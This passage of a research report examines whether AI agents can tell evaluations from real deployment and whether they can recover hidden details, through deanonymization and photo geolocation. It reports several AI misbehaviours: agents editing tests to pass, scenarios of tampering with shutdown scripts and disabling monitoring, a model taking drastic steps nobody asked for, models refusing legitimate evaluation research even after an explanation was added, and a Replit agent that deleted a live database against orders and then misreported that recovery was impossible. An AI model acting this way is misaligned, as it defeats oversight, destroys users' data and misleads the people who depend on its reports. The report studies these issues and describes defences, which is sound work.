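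Changing the task did make the models less suspicious. They mentioned testing less often when the research had an ordinary purpose, such as improving a model's mathematical ability, than when it aimed, for example, to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Opus 4.5 also tended to be more suspicious when the research would alter Opus 4.5 itself rather than another model. Across all scenarios, with reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

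Task clues may do less harm than environment clues. The institute argues that if agents do the same tasks in tests and in real use, a task that makes a model suspect it is being tested will make it equally suspicious in real use, so the test still predicts its behaviour. The argument holds only if companies give agents such tasks, and the institute thinks they probably don't yet.

### How often a test passes for real work

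Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned the pairwise comparison into a score. They paired each test transcript with many real ones and had a judge, another language model, decide which of each pair was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the test:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real session / all pairs

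If the judge mistakes a test for real use in 5 of 25 pairs, the test's realism win rate is 20%. A test that the judge always identifies scores 0%, and one that it cannot distinguish from real use scores about 50%. The institute's best result of 62% accuracy corresponds to a realism win rate of 38%.

The researchers, who did the work through an Anthropic fellowship programme, had the auditor set up five debugging jobs. Each included an automated check that no correct code could pass, and the user told the agent to repair the code without touching the checks. An agent that edits the check anyway is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job. The researchers ran each job ten times and compared the results with 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions.

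When the auditor invented everything, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. Giving it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, including a genuine bug in the plotting software Matplotlib, raised the rate to 32.8%. Real prompts and tools without the code also raised it substantially. Code less relevant to the scenario worked almost as well, though the auditor was then more likely to ignore the library and invent a project.

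The judge's explanations suggest why real material helped. For one of the debugging scenarios, the researchers counted the reasons in the explanations where the judge correctly spotted the test. With real material, these explanations cited a "too clean" session much less often, and artificial pressure or an unrealistic user somewhat less often. They cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of. This fits Kovařík and co-authors' argument that consistent detail takes a lot of effort to fake.

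The method did not help much with chatbots. The researchers gave the auditor examples of real users' messages to imitate in tests of flattery, but its messages became barely more realistic. The judge saw only the user's message in these chats, whereas much of what an agent reads in a coding session is material that a tester can copy.

### Scenarios that still look like tests

Kissane and colleagues also tried a scenario with higher stakes. An agent working through small coding tasks receives an alert that a newer model is about to replace it, and it has permission to edit the script that will shut it down. In this scenario, the realism win rate stayed near zero even with real prompts, tools and code.

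Rewriting the scenario helped more. In the new version, the agent is partway through a research project with many steps when the alert appears at the end of an ordinary tool result. The realism win rate rose to 15.0%, and adding the real material raised it to 19.3%. The agent still had the same opportunity to tamper with the script, so a better scenario can make a suspicious task somewhat more believable. But even with both changes, the judge recognized the test in about four pairs out of five.

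*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, a 2025 essay, describes an earlier experiment in which surface edits achieved even less. The experiment used scenarios from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In these scenarios, an agent with one goal learns from an internal memo that the company's managers want something else, and finds that it can switch off the system monitoring it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that these scenarios were tests at 90% to 98%. For a set of real prompts, its estimates were mostly between 10% and 35%.

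The table lists some of the features that Claude mentioned in its reasoning. The last column applies the institute's distinction to them.

| Feature | How often Claude mentioned it | Kind of clue |
|---|---|---|
| Later instructions contradict the system prompt | 97% | Task |
| Someone threatens the AI if it does not comply | 89% | Task |
| The text mentions monitoring tools and settings | 83% | Task |
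| The prompt includes documents or emails that an AI would not normally see | 74% | Environment |
| Company messages contain sensitive information | 49% | Environment |
| File paths and technical details look like bait | 43% | Environment |

The researchers had Claude rewrite the scenarios to remove whatever it had mentioned, while keeping the conflict of goals. After three to five rewrites, the scenarios hardly worked as tests any more, but Claude's estimates had not fallen and it still put the probability at 90% or higher. The researchers then had it make the prompts about four times as long, add another change of goal, soften the dilemma, and introduce jargon and typos. Together, these changes lowered the estimates only to between 80% and 90%.

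The most telling result is in the comments under the essay, where its author reports that Claude began to believe the scenarios were real when the rewrites did not have to keep the conflict of goals. The conflict was the strongest clue that a scenario was a test, but it was also what the researchers wanted to test.

Another commenter warns against drawing strong conclusions from the small drop. In their own experiments, recent Claude models tended to give estimates of either 70% to 90% or 10% to 30%, with little in between. A scenario could therefore become much more realistic with only a small change in the estimate.

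### Newer models are harder to fool

In September, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two stronger methods on newer models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticizes them and picks the most realistic. DISH runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore genuine, but the auditor still makes up the tool results.

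The tested model also acted as the judge. The table shows the realism win rates.

| Model | All scenarios, ordinary Petri | All scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary Petri | Coding scenarios, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

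Both methods made the tests harder to tell from real use for every model in the table, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognized the tests in more than 90% of pairs. In the coding scenarios, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was much easier to fool in a related experiment, mistaking the test for the real session in 66% of pairs before the researchers had made any improvements.

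High-stakes tasks explain only part of this. The researchers took the opening message of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with its original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone raised the realism win rate to 20%, so these models could find clues in the environment even when the task was ordinary and the same in both versions. The institute's near-chance result therefore may not hold for models released since. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and seeing two versions of the same job side by side may make flaws easier to spot.

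Li and colleagues found the same trend across 12 models and 746 transcripts. The probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Their work also shows that a model's answer can depend heavily on the question. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, it called at most 5% of them tests, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it called more than 89% of them tests. A developer who asked only about motivation would conclude that those benchmarks were well disguised. Li and colleagues chose the best set of questions for each model because a fixed set made some models look worse at recognizing tests than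 they were.

Asking agents directly to tell tests from real use probably overstates what they notice during a job, when nobody has suggested that they might be in a test or shown them a real session for comparison. Counting how often models raise the subject themselves probably understates what they notice. The true level of evaluation awareness should lie between the two measures, provided that models answer honestly when asked.

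Developers interpret their newest models' test results cautiously. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI also advises readers to consider the alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, ran 320 simulated audits for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it discarded audits that the judge rated as evaluation-aware before calculating how often Beam misbehaved. This removes the tests Beam openly recognized, but any that it recognized without saying so would remain in the results.

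### Tests made from real work

The most convincing tests reuse records of real work. Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of them as tests, slightly below the rate for untouched conversations. The requests came from real users, so the researchers didn't have to invent a task or setting.

Coding sessions are harder to replay because a new model may run commands that the original never ran, and the results of those commands have to come from somewhere. The researchers used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. When the simulator had no extra help, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs.

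They then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could return its original result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

With all four, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove environment clues from long technical work. But the method required complete records of the original jobs, and a newer judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

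A tester can also use a real job as the test. Reflection and the testing company Andon Labs have put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office, where it chooses the stock, sets prices and finds suppliers. Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. Andon Labs will also turn selected moments into tests that it can replay many times with different models. Beam's decisions affect real customers and money, so the task has no invented premise that could reveal it as a test. But the stakes are low, and the results may be weak evidence of how Beam would behave with access to a company's most important systems.

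### Realism and behaviour

Making the debugging scenarios more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the result was too uncertain to rely on. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure of its situation. In that case, raising the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% might not reveal the effect.

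In other experiments, models did behave better when prompts looked like real use. *StealthEval* used a linear probe to measure how test-like a prompt looked to a model, then had another model rewrite the prompts to seem more real. On average, honest answers rose by 5.26%, deceptive answers fell by 12.40% and refusals rose by 6.38%. Hsu and Arnesen also found this pattern on long tasks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realistic scenarios drew more worrying behaviour from three of their four models and less from GPT-5.5, but the realistic versions also changed the situations the models faced. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original scenarios consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic versions never combined those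 conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the original scenarios made openly, but went along with some that the realistic versions hid in routine work. The results therefore don't separate the effect of failing to recognize a test from the effect of facing a different situation.

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of thinking about being tested by editing models' reasoning, with mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. For now, developers cannot count on hiding environment clues to change how an agent behaves.

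### Real use mistaken for a test

Models also mistake real use for tests. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate real transcripts one at a time, it was sometimes confident that a Claude Code session was a test. When they showed it pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick harmful requests as the tests most often, followed by chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations, and coding sessions least often. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. The real ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly ones in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

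Some real jobs therefore already look like tests, an effect that Kovařík and co-authors propose to create deliberately. A developer cannot rely on it happening by accident, because it varies from model to model and occurs mostly with strange or harmful requests. An ordinary job, such as an invoice repair, would probably still look real.

### What a developer can standardize

The billing company could remove many environment clues by running tests and real jobs in the same software, with the same system prompt, tools and reminders. The testers in these experiments tried to make their invented projects as untidy as real ones. Because the company, unlike the testers, also controls the real jobs, it could instead give the agent a small, tidy extract of the real project and prepare its test projects the same way, so that both would look "too clean". The agent might then lack a file it needs, and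 nobody has measured how often that would happen.

Tool results need the most care because inconsistencies in them revealed tests even when the rest of the material was real. Running real commands on a copy of the code, in both tests and real jobs, would avoid most of these inconsistencies. The company should then repeat the pairwise comparison with each new model, because changes that hid tests from one model may not hide them from its successor.

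It should also be careful about giving this work to an agent. An institute researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a context file explaining why the research mattered, and Opus 4.5 still refused with the explanation.

Task clues come from what the company asks the agent to do. If the agent has to publish its repair to live servers, it will know that it can affect live servers, however carefully the company has edited its files. The company could remove this clue by having the agent only write the repair and an engineer publish it. Testers have less freedom to narrow the task, because a test of whether an agent will disable its monitoring has to include monitoring that the agent could disable.

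## Language models that recover removed details

The most serious technical objection to withholding deployment information is that a capable model can work out facts nobody gave it. A developer can delete the billing company's name, but the agent may recover it from the remaining details, a web search or what it learned in training. Researchers have measured this ability mainly by asking models to identify people and work out where photographs were taken. They have also tested whether models can correctly give the date and name the company that made them.

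### Guesses from ordinary posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal details, including location, age, sex and income. In the paper's example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there.

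GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the details overall, including 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. A guess counted as right if it matched the researchers' labels, which they had also inferred from the comments. The models had only the comments, while the researchers could also use search engines and see the names of the forums. The models still cost about a hundredth as much as the researchers and took about a 240th of the time.

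The researchers then ran the comments through commercial software that replaced places, names, organizations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4 still got about 55% of the locations right. The software worked best when the commenter had stated a detail outright. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest details, but by less than 8 points on the hardest, which depend on hints such as local slang.

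### Naming people from anonymized text

By 2026, agents with web search could often identify people from such hints. Anthropic had released 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. In January, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to their published work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on more people. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts and removed names, account names and links. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search took minutes and cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think the same work could take a human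 investigator hours.

In a second experiment, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software picked the 100 accounts closest in meaning to each profile, one model chose the best match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence cutoff set so that 99% of accepted matches were right, the researchers found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1%.

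A larger pool of candidates gave these people little extra protection. When the researchers accepted matches that were right 90% of the time, they found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The amount each person had written mattered much more. In a test on film forums, the method linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both forums and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A long agent session similarly gives a model more details to match.

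People who link their accounts publicly may be easier to identify than those who try to stay anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 interviews instead of real posts. A model wrote the interviews from public facts about real people, leaving out names and employers, and human judges could not tell them from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people, in an average of 41 to 258 seconds per person. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the guesses the models marked as high-confidence were right.

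The models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the difference to public records, in which a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits. A company that publishes detailed documentation and names its customers is probably easier to identify, like the professors.

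The overall rates are much higher than they would be for an average person, because everyone in the test had a public profile. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could confirm only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

The researchers had also told the models to identify people, an instruction that an agent repairing invoices would not receive. But Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals unprompted, though they did so more often when asked.

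### Locating photographs

An agent that works from screenshots or uploaded images can also work out its location from a photograph. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Where You Think* with 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of the correct location and 58.5% within 25 km, for less than 20 cents a photo.

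The researchers had the models list the clues in a photo and then narrow the location from country to street, with the help of web searches. With this procedure, GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 7.6% when asked only for the location. A developer who checks a filter with one simple question may therefore greatly underestimate what a model can infer.

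Models seem to locate photos better than most people. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 located private photos far more accurately than non-experts. Results against experts are mixed. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that an agent with three views of a place beat the top tier of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate street scenes. In November 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world finals (*GeoGuesser Bench*). The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. The finalists played under different conditions, with one minute and a map, while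 the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

When Mao and colleagues cropped every view of the scene to its top or bottom half, Opus 4.8, the strongest model tested, kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 33%. A filter that works against one model may therefore do almost nothing against a stronger one.

A model that declines to guess may still be able to guess accurately. On a second set of 80 places, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points because it often replied that it did not know, which scored zero. It averaged 4,324 on the places it answered, though these may have been the easier ones.

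### A workplace described in general terms

An agent can still identify a workplace by combining generalized details. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still describes a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. Suppose the billing company's developer rewrites the project's context file in general terms, without any names, cities or dates. The counts in this table are invented.

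| What the agent reads | Companies that fit everything so far |
|---|---|
| A software company in France | 20,000 |
| It sells billing software | 400 |
| Its customers are water utilities | 12 |
| It bills in euros and Swiss francs | 3 |
| It is replacing an old system written in COBOL | 1 |

An agent with web search could find the company through a job advertisement for COBOL programmers. To prevent this, the developer could change "water utilities" to "businesses". If 40 of the 400 billing companies use both currencies, and five of those are replacing a COBOL system, the description would then fit five companies.

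But the code still calculates charges from cubic metres of water. The agent has to read that code to repair it, so it can work out who the customers are and trace the code to a single company.

### The date, the developer and the deployment

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure what models know about their own situation. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some are about a model's training or where it is deployed, and others test whether it can recognize its own writing.

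What the dataset measures is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, notes that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on a general-knowledge test, so it may partly measure general ability. The review calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicting, partly because a model that recognizes a public test may just remember it.

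Newer experiments on single facts are easier to interpret. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants behave as if the current year were within a year of the end of their training data. If a developer hides the date, a model that has been in use for two years may therefore behave as if the date were much earlier than it is. It will stop doing so if it finds a recent date in a file or on a web page.

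Some models are also wrong about who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and suggests that they learned this from training text connected with the leading companies. Models that reason before answering may do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four such models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and they gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

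A model's developer is the same in every job, so knowing it reveals little about a particular deployment. Knowing which organization is behind a codebase reveals much more, and the code can identify that organization directly. Lermen and colleagues removed links to people's code repositories before their test because a repository identifies its owner. Without such links, an agent would have to combine smaller details, as the models did with the interviews.

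### Knowledge held in the weights

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Filtering prompts, files or tool results does not change the weights. A filter can remove a cue that would lead the model to a fact, but another cue may still lead the model to it.

This knowledge can be enough to identify someone. Three of the models in Wen and Li's experiment named between 15% and 28% of the people without web search. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were also among the five best with search. In nearly half of their correct answers with search, these two models looked up the person's name before it had appeared in any search result, which suggests they had already guessed it.

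When the researchers gave those interviews to the same two models without search, the models still named about 80% of the people. For interviews where the name had first appeared in a search result, they named only 25% and 18%. Cutting off web access would therefore protect most people whose names a model finds through search, but few of those it names from its training data.

A developer could instead leave sensitive material out of a model's training data. Berglund and colleagues' experiments with invented chatbots suggest that this would be difficult, because their models learned a fact from scattered paraphrases of it. To keep a model from knowing how a safety test works, a developer would have to remove the original paper and any blog posts, discussions and code that describe the test, since these could teach the model the same thing.

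The experiments on the current year offer some indirect evidence that leaving material out can work. Models treat a year near the end of their training data as the present, presumably because they have read little or nothing about later years. Correcting them afterwards works less well. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* finds that existing methods of updating the year a model states do not reliably change the year it implicitly associates with the present. It may therefore be easier to keep a fact out of a model than to overwrite it later. However, neither group of researchers tried removing facts about companies or tests from a large model's training data.

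Leaving public billing code out of the training data might also make a model worse at repairing invoices, and most companies that use agents can't control how others train the models. The billing company could choose a model whose training data ended before it published its code, but an agent with web search could still find that code.

### Anonymizers that test their own work

Some anonymizers use a language model to look for personal details that another model could infer from a text. The model guesses the details, rewrites the passages that revealed them, and repeats the process until its guesses fail or it reaches a set number of rounds. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, improved on this method with a system called AURA.

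AURA first uses an agent with web search to list the details that could identify this particular person, in addition to eight standard ones such as age and occupation. It then runs the cycle of guessing and rewriting to find the risky passages. Finally, it writes several replacements for those passages, has a model try to guess the details again, and picks the least revealing version, breaking ties in favor of the one that keeps more useful information.

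The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified. Three models with web search tried to identify the people again from the altered text. In the table, "information kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs of facts that another model could still recover. Each pair combines a fact about the person's background with something from their answers.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
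|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which masks names, dates and similar details | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| Earlier anonymizer with repeated guesses and rewrites | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with its tailored list of details | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

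Most of AURA's privacy advantage comes from the tailored list. When AURA used only the eight standard details and the same underlying model as the earlier anonymizer, the three attackers identified about 11 people on average with either method. A fixed list, such as HIPAA's 18 identifiers, misses details that are unusual for one person.

AURA still loses about a quarter of the information, which could be too much for an agent. It also doesn't guarantee that a stronger model can't recover the removed details. Like other paraphrasing methods, it works better on prose than on code.

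### Removing, falsifying or forbidding

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their interviews, in all of which at least one model had identified the interviewee. Twelve set-ups identified an average of 75.1% of the interviewees from the original text. Masking names and similar details lowered the average only to 62.0%, and Kimi K3 still identified 85.3%.

Targeted changes worked much better. The researchers trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that had identified people. Removing those passages, which made up 2.6% of the text, lowered the average to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Removal is better for an agent because it protected people about as well and does not give the agent false facts.

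False details had a clearer advantage over removal in photographs. Removing the revealing clues lowered the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of their true location from 17.0% to 10.9%. Shi and colleagues lowered it to 2.5% by replacing a few clues in each photo with ones that pointed to another, similar-looking place. False clues suit someone posting a holiday photo, but they could mislead an agent that has to act on the photo.

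Telling the models not to identify anyone produced the lowest average, 21.6%, but it mainly changed what they wrote. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, but the person's name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. An instruction like this can stop an agent from revealing the company it works for, but it doesn't reliably stop the agent from finding out.

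The billing company could adapt the method of repeated guesses to deployment information. It would give the record of a finished job to a model with the same web access as the agent, and ask the model to name the company, the date and whoever reviews the work. The company would then remove the details behind any correct guesses from future jobs and test again. It should use the strongest model it can get, since a weaker one may miss what the agent would notice. If a correct guess depends on code that the agent has to repair, the company will have to accept that the agent can make the same guess.

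## What commercial agents are told, and the cost of telling them less

Most companies that sell agents describe an agent's surroundings to it at the start of every session so that it wastes less time finding out. A company that wants its agents to know less has to change this default.

### What two products provide by default

Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, both give the model a description of its setting before it starts work. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and OpenClaw, and on two developers' notes about Claude Code, *Anatomy of a Claude Code Session* (2026) and *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026).

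| Item | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Current date | Local date and time zone |
| Machine | Platform, shell and operating system version | Host and operating system |
| Working folder | Yes | Yes |
| Version history | Current branch, uncommitted changes and recent commits | Location of the project's repository |
| Model | Name and the date its training data ends | Name |
| Stored text | Instruction files, and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of notes from earlier sessions | Files from the workspace |

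The agent also learns from OpenClaw's prompt whether it is in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can affect. This gives it a strong clue from the start about how much damage it could do.

Anthropic's list of startup items has no entry for the user's name or employer, but the agent can learn both in other ways. Claude Code's notes from earlier sessions can cover the user's role, preferences and deadlines. According to *Context Management*, an outsider's reconstruction of how the product works, the summary of the version history includes the user's name. At the billing company, the folder name `/home/claire/lyon-billing` alone would give the agent an employee's first name, a city and a line of business.

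Anthropic's *Explore the context window* breaks down an example session into tokens, the word fragments that models process. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request. The description of the machine takes up 280 of these, and two files of standing instructions take up 2,120. The agent then reads four source files totaling another 6,900 tokens. Deleting the machine description would therefore leave most of what the agent could learn from.

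### What a company can switch off

Companies can remove some of these items if they build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming kit based on Claude Code. They can keep out the instruction files by passing an empty list of settings sources. If they write their own system prompt or use the kit's minimal one, the session starts without the summary of the version history. However, Anthropic notes that the minimal prompt also omits Claude Code's security and safety instructions, so a company that chooses it to hide the project's history has to supply those itself.

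Other settings remove less than they appear to. `excludeDynamicSections` moves details that differ between users from the system prompt to the first user message, where the model still reads them. Claude Code also sends the working folder and the operating system in the conversation, so replacing the system prompt will not necessarily remove them.

Claude Code can also look up most of what a company switches off, because it can run any command its user can. A company can block particular commands, such as the one that prints the project's history, but the same names and dates may appear in the files.

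Delegation can limit knowledge more effectively. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a subagent, a second instance of the model that starts without the earlier conversation or the main session's stored notes. In Anthropic's example, the subagent receives a 120-token written task, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. The billing company could delegate the date calculation this way, and the subagent would never see the discussion of which customer complained. It would still load the project's instruction file, unless the company used one of the two built-in subagents that skip it.

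### What privacy professionals advise

Privacy professionals advise companies to decide what an agent needs before they switch it on. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber, a company lawyer, recommends assessing every field an agent can reach and recording the reasons. A purchasing agent may need only a supplier's risk score, for example, not the supplier's entire litigation files. If an agent must use a service abroad, a yes-or-no answer to an identity check may be enough. Webber also recommends giving agents data only for as long as they need it and deleting it soon afterwards, often within about 30 days.

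Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI*, a guide for the university's staff and students, similarly recommends read-only access unless the agent has to change something, separate accounts for agents, and little or no stored memory. It also warns against putting sensitive data in prompts, notes or tool descriptions.

Both are about protecting data and preventing accidents, so neither covers whether an agent can tell real use from a test. Some of their advice would still make the two harder to tell apart, since an agent with access to one folder cannot read the others. But Stanford's suggestion to try an agent in a test environment or a "dry-run" mode first could make it easier, because an agent that can see it is in such a mode knows that its actions have no real effect.

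### How much instruction files help

The best controlled evidence on how extra context affects coding agents comes from research on instruction files such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while raising costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant.

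Poorly written files probably don't explain the lack of benefit. Khatri also found no measurable effect on correctness, using only projects whose files scored "Good" or "Excellent".

Judging by the agents' behaviour, a better explanation is that the files' instructions led them to run more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Most of the files also gave an overview of the project, but agents seemed not to need it, since those with an overview took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as those without one. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, even spent steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it when its text was already in the prompt.

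Instructions mattered most for things an agent would not think of on its own. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python software, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. Agents used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it did not. If the billing company requires every database change to go through its own program, an agent that has not been told about it will almost certainly make the change some other way.

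*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that a file reduced agents' work instead of increasing it. With a file, agents produced 20% less text on average and finished 20% sooner, in 130 seconds instead of 163. The reduction in text came mainly from a small number of runs with very high output. The studies may differ because a file saves more work than it adds when it stops an agent from getting lost, but only adds work when the agent would have managed without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that one short project-specific command may prevent enough failed exploration to outweigh the text it adds.

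Instruction files mostly describe code, not a deployment, but *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also contains a piece of more direct evidence. For the 138 tasks from less well-known projects, the researchers deleted the version history and the links to the servers that host the code. Nobody ran the same tasks with the history included, so the effect of deleting it on the agents' performance is unknown. All the tasks were also in Python, which models are well trained on. An agent working in a less common language might depend more on what a company tells it.

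Missing context clearly causes failures when the task depends on the missing fact, as with the map requests that Li and Xu's filter broke. Benchmarks for coding agents would miss many of the more serious failures, because they check whether the code passes its tests and have no live system for the agent to damage.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that builds and hosts software from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. He was using the agent to build an app and posting about it online each day. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. By Lemkin's account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

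It is hard to tell whether the agent knew the database was live. In the chat afterwards, it acknowledged that it had destroyed production data during a freeze, but a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what influenced its action at the time. The agent was working in a development environment connected to the production database, which made its situation ambiguous. An engineer who saw only the development environment might also have assumed that it held no real data.

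The agent had already ignored a direct order not to change anything, and that order applied whether or not the database was live. More information, such as a clear label on the database, might have helped but would not have been a reliable fix.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. The main one was to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on an app could no longer reach the app's live data. Replit also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them, and gave the agent better access to the company's documentation. Better access to documentation gave the agent more information, but only separating the databases would have prevented the deletion regardless of what the agent knew or how it reasoned.

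Claude Code has the same weak point. It saves a copy of each file before changing it so that users can undo edits, but Anthropic warns that this cannot undo changes to databases and other remote systems. For those, users have to rely on permissions. In the default mode for most interactive sessions, a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

Separation also reduces the drawbacks of withholding information. If the billing agent can reach only a copy of the database, it does not need to know whether a live one exists, and the company can fix a mistake by making a fresh copy. The company can use the same arrangement in tests, so the agent cannot tell from the copy whether it is being tested. If a fault appeared only in live data, the agent would need to know more, and an engineer could run the query and pass on the result.

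### Agents that took a live network for a simulation

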